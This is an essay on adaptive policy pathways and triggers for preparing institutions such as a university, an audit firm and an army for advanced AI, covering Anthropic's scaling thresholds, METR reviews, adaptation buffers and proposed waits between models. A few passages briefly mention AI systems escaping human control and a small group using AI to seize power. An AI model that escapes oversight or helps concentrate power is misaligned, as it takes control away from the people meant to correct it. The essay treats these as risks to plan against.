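*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method from Dutch water management for deciding what to do now and what to leave until later. Planners define success, then estimate when the current policy will stop achieving it. This sell-by date differs between scenarios and only needs to be roughly right. They list other actions, estimate a sell-by date for each, and draw a map like a metro plan, with stations where they can change to another action when one reaches its sell-by date. They then choose a preferred route, keep the alternatives open, and set triggers, which are observable events, named in advance, that start, enlarge, pause or reverse a planned change.

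Haasnoot and colleagues use the example of the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. They estimated that current policy would provide enough water for about 30 years, and minor improvements for about ten more. Raising the lake by 10 centimetres each spring would work until the 2050s, and raising it by 1.1 metres would work beyond 2100 but cost far more. The government therefore did not need to rebuild the lake's infrastructure yet, but only to prevent building in places that would make a higher lake impossible. Newer model results suggested that current policy might last about 50 years, which pushed back the date for the next action but did not change the order of the actions.

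For the accounting degree, the university could define success as at least one suitable opening for every graduate. Suppose that local firms now offer 300 such openings a year. The adviser forecasts a 60% fall in five years, or about 17% a year, while in a milder scenario openings fall by 5% a year. At the faster rate there would be about 207 openings in 2028 and 172 in 2029, so the last class of 200 with enough openings graduates in 2028. Those students started in 2024, and if the adviser is right, the university has been admitting too many ever since.

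| Action | Last year students can safely commit if openings fall 17% a year | Last year if openings fall 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Admit 200 a year to accounting | 2024 | 2029 |
| Admit 100 a year to accounting | 2027 | 2043 |
| Teach business and accounting together for two years, then let 200 choose accounting | 2026 | 2031 |
| The same, but let 100 choose accounting | 2029 | 2045 |

The shared course gives the university two more years to decide, because students commit to accounting two years before they graduate instead of four. The university can admit 200 students to the shared course in 2027 and wait until spring 2029 to decide how many of them may continue in accounting. By then it will have counted the openings for 2028, which would be about 207 in the faster scenario and 271 in the milder one. It could offer 100 accounting places if the count is below 240 and 200 otherwise. At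 the faster rate, even 100 places would be slightly too many for the students who choose in 2030, so the university should have a further cut ready by then.

A recession could push the count below 240 for reasons unrelated to AI, but a mistaken cut would affect only one year group. The greater risk is that the plan depends on business graduates finding work. If AI reduces their openings too, the shared course will have moved the problem to another department.

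### Have users of these methods done better?

The best evidence concerns adaptive pathways, and it covers planning more than outcomes. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues examined 238 papers and added their own experience and workshop comments in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (2024). Planners reported more confidence in their decisions and noticed sooner when a choice would close off others. In South Australia, officials and residents were relieved to learn that they did not have to pay for everything at once.

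Institutions have fully carried out few of these pathways. The review attributes this to planning rules designed for fixed plans, officials' reluctance to leave developers uncertain, and pressure for quick profits combined with short political terms. Only 18 papers identified indicators to monitor, and 13 set values that would trigger action. In one case, planners learned more about the uncertainty of sea-level rise and then used it to justify a fixed solution. American courts have rejected some agencies' adaptive water plans for being too vague about how the agencies would meet their legal duties.

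None of this shows that planners who use pathways make better decisions than those who don't. Two of the review's authors also helped create the method. The 2013 paper quotes Dewar, who explains that following a single plan over time proves nothing about the method unless a competing plan runs in parallel. The university can't make that comparison because it can't run its accounting degree under two plans at once. The case for these methods therefore rests on logic and users' opinions, and an institution should spend weeks rather than years on them.

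### Writing a trigger

A usable trigger consists of an indicator that anyone can observe, a threshold, an owner who checks the indicator, a lead time, and the action that follows. The audit firm and the university might write triggers like this.

| Forecast it concerns | Indicator and threshold | Owner | Lead time | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Reviewers accept without changes 45 of 50 past audits that the AI has redone | The firm's head of audit quality | 3 months | Try the system in one office |
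| Adoption | AI prepares 18% of the firm's files | The firm's head of training | 18 months | Start teaching every junior to check AI's work |
| Effect | Local firms offer fewer than 240 graduate openings in 2028 | The university's dean of business | 8 months | Offer 100 accounting places instead of 200 in autumn 2029 |

The 18% threshold comes from the lead time. Suppose the firm wants its juniors trained before AI prepares half of its files, training takes 18 months, and AI's share of files doubles every year. That share will grow by a factor of about 2.8 (2 to the power 1.5) during training, so the firm has to start when it reaches 18% (50% ÷ 2.8). If the firm waited until 50%, AI would be preparing all the files a year later, with six months of training left.

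Some indicators are too noisy to be useful. Haasnoot and colleagues warned in 2013 that extreme river floods vary so much that a few years of measurements can't show whether the climate is changing. Land use and sea level change gradually and are easier to track. Similarly, an audit firm would learn more from the share of files its reviewers had to redo each month than from one embarrassing error. A threshold can also be crossed unnoticed if nobody is responsible for monitoring it. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* addresses who should monitor what, when and for whom.

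Sarma and colleagues propose matching the trigger to the kind of policy. Safety and security measures should follow demonstrated capability, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if no one can buy it. Help for workers can wait for observed effects such as lost jobs and lower wages. Research funding should continue regardless of forecasts. But governments need years to build retraining programmes and improve unemployment insurance, so they can wait for observed effects before releasing the money, but not before starting to build the system that distributes it.

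The university has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Graduate openings are the right indicator for its decision, but they will fall only after firms have changed how they work. The university could treat AI adoption at the largest audit firms as an early warning and start small preparations then, such as designing the shared course, but cut places only if graduate openings fall.

### Have RAND's example triggers been met?

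Sarma and colleagues wrote that planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is far away if, for example, AI systems can autonomously complete software projects lasting several weeks or have substantially automated more than half of AI research.

Whether the first trigger has happened depends on how much supervision "autonomously" allows, and on whether the weeks measure a person's working time or the machine's. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models speed up their work about 12 times. At that rate, a researcher using AI finishes in two days what used to take nearly five weeks. The researcher still directs the work, so this meets a loose reading of the trigger but not a strict one. Measurement is also becoming less helpful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of METR state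 in the title of their November update that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

The second trigger has the same problem. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products. If writing code counts as research, Anthropic has passed 50%, but research also includes choosing which questions to study, and people still do much of that. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes one extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data that has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027.

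Neither example has an owner or a lead time, and Sarma and colleagues did not intend either to trigger an automatic response. They caution against "trip wires" because AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. But both events are so close to happening that a planner who relies on a distant date for advanced AI should reconsider it now. A review takes a few meetings, and agreeing on what "autonomously" means could take longer than the planner has.

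### If-then commitments at AI companies

AI companies have set their own triggers. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls them if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay releasing or even developing the model until they are ready. Governments could also make such commitments compulsory.

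Anthropic's first policy of this kind, published in 2023, required the company to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

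*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, argues in reply to critics that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if competitors did not make similar commitments. Another post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think the company broke its word, and that some now consider such promises worthless. An escape clause in the text is fair warning, but a commitment that lapses when competitors press ahead gives little protection in the situation where people most wanted it.

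Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. If a normal year's progress equals the gain from a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at twice the rate would equal the gain from an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work about ten times faster to sustain that pace, though the figure is very uncertain.

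Anthropic's account of its position changed quickly.

- **August 2026.** Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version of the report added that it was plausible the factor did exceed two.
- **5 November.** METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it wrote after reading the private version. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. From the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 and thought the public report understated the acceleration.
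- **10 November.** Anthropic told investors, in the documents for its sale of shares, that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes its explanation that this was based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

METR's larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), put recent progress at about twice the earlier rate. Mowshowitz gives its uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to show whether a company has crossed a threshold of exactly two, so the data could not have settled the argument over 1.97. A better design would attach some protections to 1.5, more to 2 and the rest to 3, so that a small measurement error would not determine whether all of them applied. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier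 thresholds with less demanding measures.

Including expected progress in the threshold was sensible, because benchmark results reflect research that has already happened, and Anthropic has told investors that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders cannot check a forecast as they can an observed event. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR could not publish the company's forecasts because Anthropic had redacted them, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the public still has to trust Anthropic's judgement.

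Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. The company plans to invest in ambitious security projects, log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish its progress for outside review. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has proposed a stronger version for governments, which would set thresholds for automated AI research in advance and give any company that crossed one incentives to move resources elsewhere.

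### How triggers fail

A trigger can come too late if its indicator lags. The delay in Anthropic's case was a matter of months, but the audit firm could lose years if it waited for a shortage of audit leaders to appear. If it compared this year's recruits with the number of audit leaders it will need in 2031, it could spot a shortfall while it still had time to hire.

An institution can also move the threshold. Some changes are improvements, since a first threshold is usually a guess. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research again before its August report, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), but a revision alone doesn't show whether the threshold became easier or harder to meet. Rewording a measure can have the same effect as moving the threshold, even if nobody intends it, as when the Census Bureau reworded its question about AI use. An institution can guard against this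 by dating every version, recording who changed it and why, and stating whether the old threshold would have been met. If it has been, the institution should take the action tied to the old threshold before adopting the new one.

Money already spent is a third obstacle. Suppose the audit firm has spent $800,000 on an AI system that will be worth $500,000 when finished. The firm should stop if finishing it costs another $600,000 and continue if finishing it costs another $200,000, even though the project as a whole will lose money, because the $800,000 is gone either way. Managers find it hard to ignore money already spent, especially when they chose the project. In an experiment that the psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976, business students who had picked a division to fund and then saw it do badly gave it more money than students who had not made the first choice. The owner of a stopping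 trigger should therefore be someone other than the project's sponsor.

Leaders also find it hard to admit a reversal in public. The US Army's promise to Congress helped keep the weight limit on Future Combat Systems in place, and DARPA did not announce that Strategic Computing had failed. An institution can make reversal easier by announcing the conditions for stopping along with the plan, so that a leader who stops is keeping a promise. It can also have pilots end on a set date unless a committee renews them, so that a manager must defend a pilot to continue it, rather than call it a failure to end it. California State University's 18-month ChatGPT contract is of this kind.

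Fully automatic triggers would keep institutions from ignoring unwelcome evidence, but they would also set off action when the measurements are wrong. The audit firm can let a threshold start a small, reversible action, such as a trial in one office, without further discussion. For a more consequential action, such as ending graduate recruitment, the trigger should require a decision by a fixed date, with written reasons if the firm decides to do nothing.

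## Preparing for advanced AI

A trigger helps an institution only if there is enough time to act between the warning and the harm. Most of the institutions described so far had plenty of time. Digital Equipment spent years repairing XCON, and radiology programmes could watch AI improve for a decade before deciding whether to shrink. Expert systems, online courses and army divisions are a reasonable guide to preparing for advanced AI if it allows as much time, but they could mislead if it allows much less.

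People disagree about this partly because they hold different beliefs about the history of technology, as Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, accepts that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but thinks a better one always takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Someone who believes this can accept every disappointment of the expert-systems era and still expect AGI soon. This belief's weakness is that anyone can choose afterwards which technologies belong on the curve. Fisher and Severini also describe an early forecast of this kind. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and concluded that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

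### Why past cases might be a good guide

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change. For example, they say AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, four for discovery and eight for trials and approval. If AI made discovery ten times faster, the total would fall to 8.4 years, and even instant discovery would leave eight. If regulators and drug companies also found a safe way to halve the time for trials and approval, that would save another four years, slightly more than the 3.6 saved by faster discovery, and bring the total to 4.4.

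The past cases fit this argument well. American radiologists kept their jobs partly because public insurers pay only for a physician's reading, and a better image model doesn't change that rule. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that in safety-critical fields adoption trails invention by decades. If so, most institutions will see the effects of AI coming, and their main task is to reform themselves and build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They have a stake in this claim, since they made it while announcing a research organization to work on resilience, but that doesn't affect the reasoning about slow steps.

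### Four reasons it might not be

Recent forecasts of AI capability have often underestimated progress. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. On a test of competition mathematics, the actual score was in the far upper tail of what forecasters had thought possible. By the second year, machine learning researchers had adjusted, but superforecasters were still guessing too low. A planner who relies on the experts' median date could therefore be badly surprised. A counterargument is that benchmark scores do not measure AI's effects in the world, and that firms' forecasts of their own use of AI have recently been close to correct.

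AI might also do much of the work of its own adoption. Digital Equipment needed a 12-person group to maintain XCON, and factories had to change their layouts before they gained much from electricity. An AI system good enough to carry out an audit could probably also write the firm's new procedures, convert its old files and tutor its staff, so changes that once took years might take months. But a partner would still have to accept liability for the audit, a client would have to trust it, and a regulator might have to change a rule. People also need time to learn the tools. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools, possibly because they were still learning to use them. Those tools dated from early 2025 and are now badly out of date.

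People who expect fast change can answer that it doesn't depend on converting the old firm. A new audit firm could start with AI and 20 accountants and take the old firm's clients while the old firm was still deciding how to change its procedures. The slowness of existing institutions would then protect them for only a few years. The new firm would still need a qualified person to sign each set of accounts, so the law would limit its speed too, but it wouldn't be slowed by the habits of a 500-person firm.

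Progress inside the leading AI companies has also sped up. An 11-week METR study found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and sees no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. If models speed up the research that produces their successors, forecasts based on past trends will predict advances too late.

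It is uncertain how much this matters outside the laboratory. Lorica reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear right answers. Kapoor and colleagues think AI is much weaker on open-ended work, and when they asked leading AI agents to produce research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models. Sarma and colleagues object that companies may have to automate more research just to maintain their present pace. METR's study weakens that objection, because it measured how fast the models improved and found an acceleration.

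Finally, some harms cannot be undone. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, and that some outcomes of that period could be permanent, such as a small group using AI to seize power. They conclude that some preparation has to happen before AI is capable enough to help with it. The past cases offer little guidance here because society recovered from every mistake in them. For example, the US Army replaced the Pentomic division, and Britain went back to buying fighters.

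Excessive preparation can cause lasting harm too. Sarma and colleagues warn that barriers to open-source development could concentrate power in a few leading laboratories. That concentration might be as hard to reverse as the dangers that led a government to impose the barriers. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a good reason to prepare early, but not to choose drastic measures.

### Slow institutions as a protection and as a danger

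Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Kapoor and colleagues all think that institutions are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He worries that governments will respond to AI too late, while Kapoor and colleagues think that the same slowness delays AI's effects.

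Both may be right, but about different effects. A hospital has to agree before software can read its scans, so its caution slows adoption. A criminal who uses AI to break into the hospital's network does not need its agreement, and the hospital's caution about buying new software may even help the criminal. The history of adoption is therefore a good guide to how soon hospitals will rely on AI, but it is nearly useless for predicting when attackers will use it.

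The university with the accounting degree and the audit firm are mostly concerned with the first kind of effect, which needs an institution's cooperation. An army has to consider that an enemy may adopt AI faster than it does, and every institution with a computer network has to consider attackers. Even if an institution has been right to wait for evidence about jobs, waiting for evidence about security could be a mistake.

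### Adaptation buffers

Some proposals don't depend on a particular date. Toner observes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the best model costs more to train every year, while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability drops quickly. A capability that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a powerful laptop a couple of years later. Trying to keep a dangerous capability from everyone forever would therefore require increasingly intrusive controls that work less and less well.

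Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, suggests strengthening defences during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During that time people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Suppose that in January 2028 a developer finds that its unreleased model can break into the software that controls water treatment plants, and that two years later anyone can run an equally capable model. A water company that needs 30 months to replace the software would be unprotected for six months. Developers could close the gap by holding back such models for another six months. Better testing could also close it, by showing in mid-2027 that the capability was coming. Toner recommends work on both. If the wide release came only six months after the discovery, which she considers possible, the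 company would be unprotected for two years and would have to rely on measures that take only weeks, such as training staff to run the plant by hand.

Buffers suit uncertain dates because they start with an observed event. Someone must still be responsible for running the tests and warning the water company. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if several such threats arrive within a few years. She also doesn't expect buffers to help much with AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than themselves.

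In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of use, which is narrower than adapting to a forecast. They argue that controlling which systems companies build and who gets them becomes harder as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. They see adaptation as a complement to these controls.

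Bernardi and colleagues group measures for adapting to AI by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. An audit firm might worry that clients will use AI to forge bank statements. A law that makes company directors personally liable for forged evidence would help avoid the forgeries. Auditors could defend against them by getting every balance directly from the bank. Insurance for investors would remedy some of the loss. The firm can start getting balances from banks next month without knowing when AGI will arrive or how good the forgeries already are.

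### A wait between models

In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The second essay proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a much more capable model, during which the company could not use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could extend the period.

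Anthropic has adopted a shorter, 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter wait to investor pressure to keep up with competitors. The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and says this let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

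Waiting for a new model delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work *g* times as fast. In a wait of *w* days, they do work that would have taken *w*/*g* days with the new model, so they lose *w* × (1 − 1/*g*) days. In a 60-day wait, they lose 10 days if the new model would make research 20% faster, 30 if it would double their speed, and 48 if it would make them five times as fast. Each new model brings another wait, so the delays add up.

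Two recent estimates account for this. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, published the project's figures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay to superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any person.

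| Length of wait | AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later, for a wait of 60–90 days | About 3.5–5 months later, for a wait of 60–90 days | 126 days later |

The estimates agree largely because they come from the same model of AI progress, so they do not confirm each other. Lifland's estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and assume that companies apply the wait to every small improvement from January 2027. The project's modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week training delay, during which its other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

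In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two. By Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, so gaining even a year would take a much longer wait. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, it would take about 174 days (60 × 365 ÷ 126). It would probably take more, because the delay per day of waiting falls from 2.6 days for a 14-day wait to 2.1 days for a 60-day wait.

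Lifland considers the proposal a good first step, but thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years, and wants AI research to pause while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate and assumes six more generations of models once self-improvement takes off. One 14-day wait per generation would add up to 84 days of delay, even if all research stopped during each wait.

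Unlike most preparations, the wait delays a company more when progress is faster. The company loses a few days if new models are only slightly better than old ones, but nearly the whole wait if each is much better. The longer delay comes when the company most needs to examine a new model before that model influences its successors. Nobody has to forecast a date for this to work. But 60 days is only enough time for a company to run tests, not for a university to redesign a degree or a government to set up a retraining scheme.

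### Sorting preparations by date

Sarma and colleagues divide preparations into those that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives, such as the expertise and testing capacity they want governments to build first, and those that make sense only if it arrives at a certain time. Imposing strict safety requirements in the near term assumes that advanced AI will arrive soon, while postponing policies for workers assumes that it is far off. The researchers ask decision-makers to state openly which arrival date each policy depends on.

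The table applies this to ten preparations by an army, the audit firm and the university with the accounting degree, all starting in 2027. The set-up times are rough guesses. "Arrival" means the arrival of AGI.

| Preparation | Time to set up | Arrival by the end of 2029 | Arrival around 2035 | Arrival after 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **University:** teach business and accounting together for two years | Months | Useful; students who start in autumn 2027 choose in 2029 | Useful | Useful, at a small cost |
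| **University:** hold more supervised and oral exams | Months | Useful | Useful | Useful; chatbots already write essays |
| **University:** close the accounting degree | 4 years, to teach out current students | Probably right | Four year groups too early | At least 14 year groups too early |
| **Army:** practise planning without AI tools | Weeks | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| **Army:** replace old software on vital networks | 3–5 years | Partly ready | Useful | Useful |
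| **Army:** equip one trial brigade with autonomous weapons | 1–2 years | Useful, just in time | Useful | Lessons last, equipment does not |
| **Army:** rebuild every division around autonomous weapons | 5–10 years | Caught halfway through | Right only if it chose the right weapons | Much of the equipment obsolete |
| **Firm:** employ people to test AI systems | 6 months | Useful | Useful | Useful; the firm already buys AI |
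| **Firm:** sign a ten-year contract with one AI supplier | Months | Tied to one supplier during rapid change | Same, until 2037 | Contract over before arrival |
| **Firm:** stop recruiting graduates | None | Saves money | Short of audit leaders from about 2031 | Short of audit leaders from about 2031 |

Six of the ten measures would be useful on any of the three dates, though the army's new software would be only partly ready by the earliest. The usefulness of closing the degree, rebuilding every division and ending graduate recruitment depends on the date. The ten-year contract pays off only if prices rise and the supplier stays among the best, and AGI's arrival would not guarantee either.

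Rebuilding the army is the most expensive item and would take more than three years, so it does not suit even the earliest forecast date. If the army's leaders expected AGI by 2029, they would do better to start the drills immediately and protect a few vital networks than to order new divisions.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planning for harder scenarios often yields tools that also work in easier ones. Testing staff and manual drills fit this pattern, but the Pentomic division was too light for an ordinary war. An institution can check its plans by asking what effect each preparation would have if the predicted change never came. For example, a trial brigade would still have trained its soldiers, while closing a degree would have left the university without its lecturers or accreditation.

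The review also contends that the difference between AGI arriving in 2027 and in 2030 is "of limited operational consequence". That may be true for a government deciding whether to build testing facilities, but the difference matters to a student who started a four-year degree in 2026 and will graduate in 2030, or to an army whose new network software will be ready in 2031.

A missing accountant costs the firm three times as much as a surplus one, so refusing to hire a graduate is worthwhile only if there is more than a 75% chance that the firm will not need that person. To stop all recruitment in 2027, the partners would have to be more than 75% sure both that AGI will arrive within about three years and that it will leave the firm with no work for any of that year's intake, a stronger claim than the university's adviser made.

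### Who pays for each mistake

Whether an institution prepares sensibly also depends on who would bear the cost of each error.

| Preparation | Who pays if it proves needless | Who pays if it proves missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared first two years | Lecturers who rewrite courses; students who wanted to specialize at once | Students who committed to accounting too soon |
| Supervised and oral exams | Examiners; students who need flexible hours | Honest students; employers who trust the degree |
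| Closing the degree | Applicants, dismissed lecturers, firms that need accountants | Graduates who cannot find work |
| Practice without AI tools | Soldiers, in training time | Soldiers, and the people they defend |
| New software on vital networks | Taxpayers | Soldiers, and civilians who rely on the same networks |
| A trial brigade | Taxpayers, modestly | Soldiers who have to learn during a war |
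| Rebuilding every division | Taxpayers; soldiers sent to fight a different war | Soldiers facing a better-equipped enemy |
| Staff who test AI | The firm's partners | Clients, and investors who rely on wrong accounts |
| A ten-year contract | The firm's partners and staff | The firm's partners, if prices rise |
| Ending graduate recruitment | Graduates at once; the partners some years later | The partners, in surplus salaries; recruits they later dismiss |

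The audit firm's partners would pay the full salaries of its testing staff, while much of the benefit would go to outside investors. If the firm ends graduate recruitment, the partners save money immediately, and much of the harm falls on young people who do not yet work there. Left to themselves, the partners are therefore likely to do too little of the cheap preparation that helps whenever advanced AI arrives, and too much drastic preparation. Universities face a similar problem when they close a degree, since the applicants they turn away have no say in the decision.

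Outside rules can correct some of this. Amodei wants legislation requiring AI companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. Lifland, who disagrees with much of the essay, supports all three. An audit regulator could similarly require any firm that relies on AI to show how it tests each new version. The firm could start with the 50 past audits it already uses to decide on a trial, and keep them from its suppliers so that nobody can train a model on the answers. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s, so the firm should repeat the test whenever its supplier changes the model.
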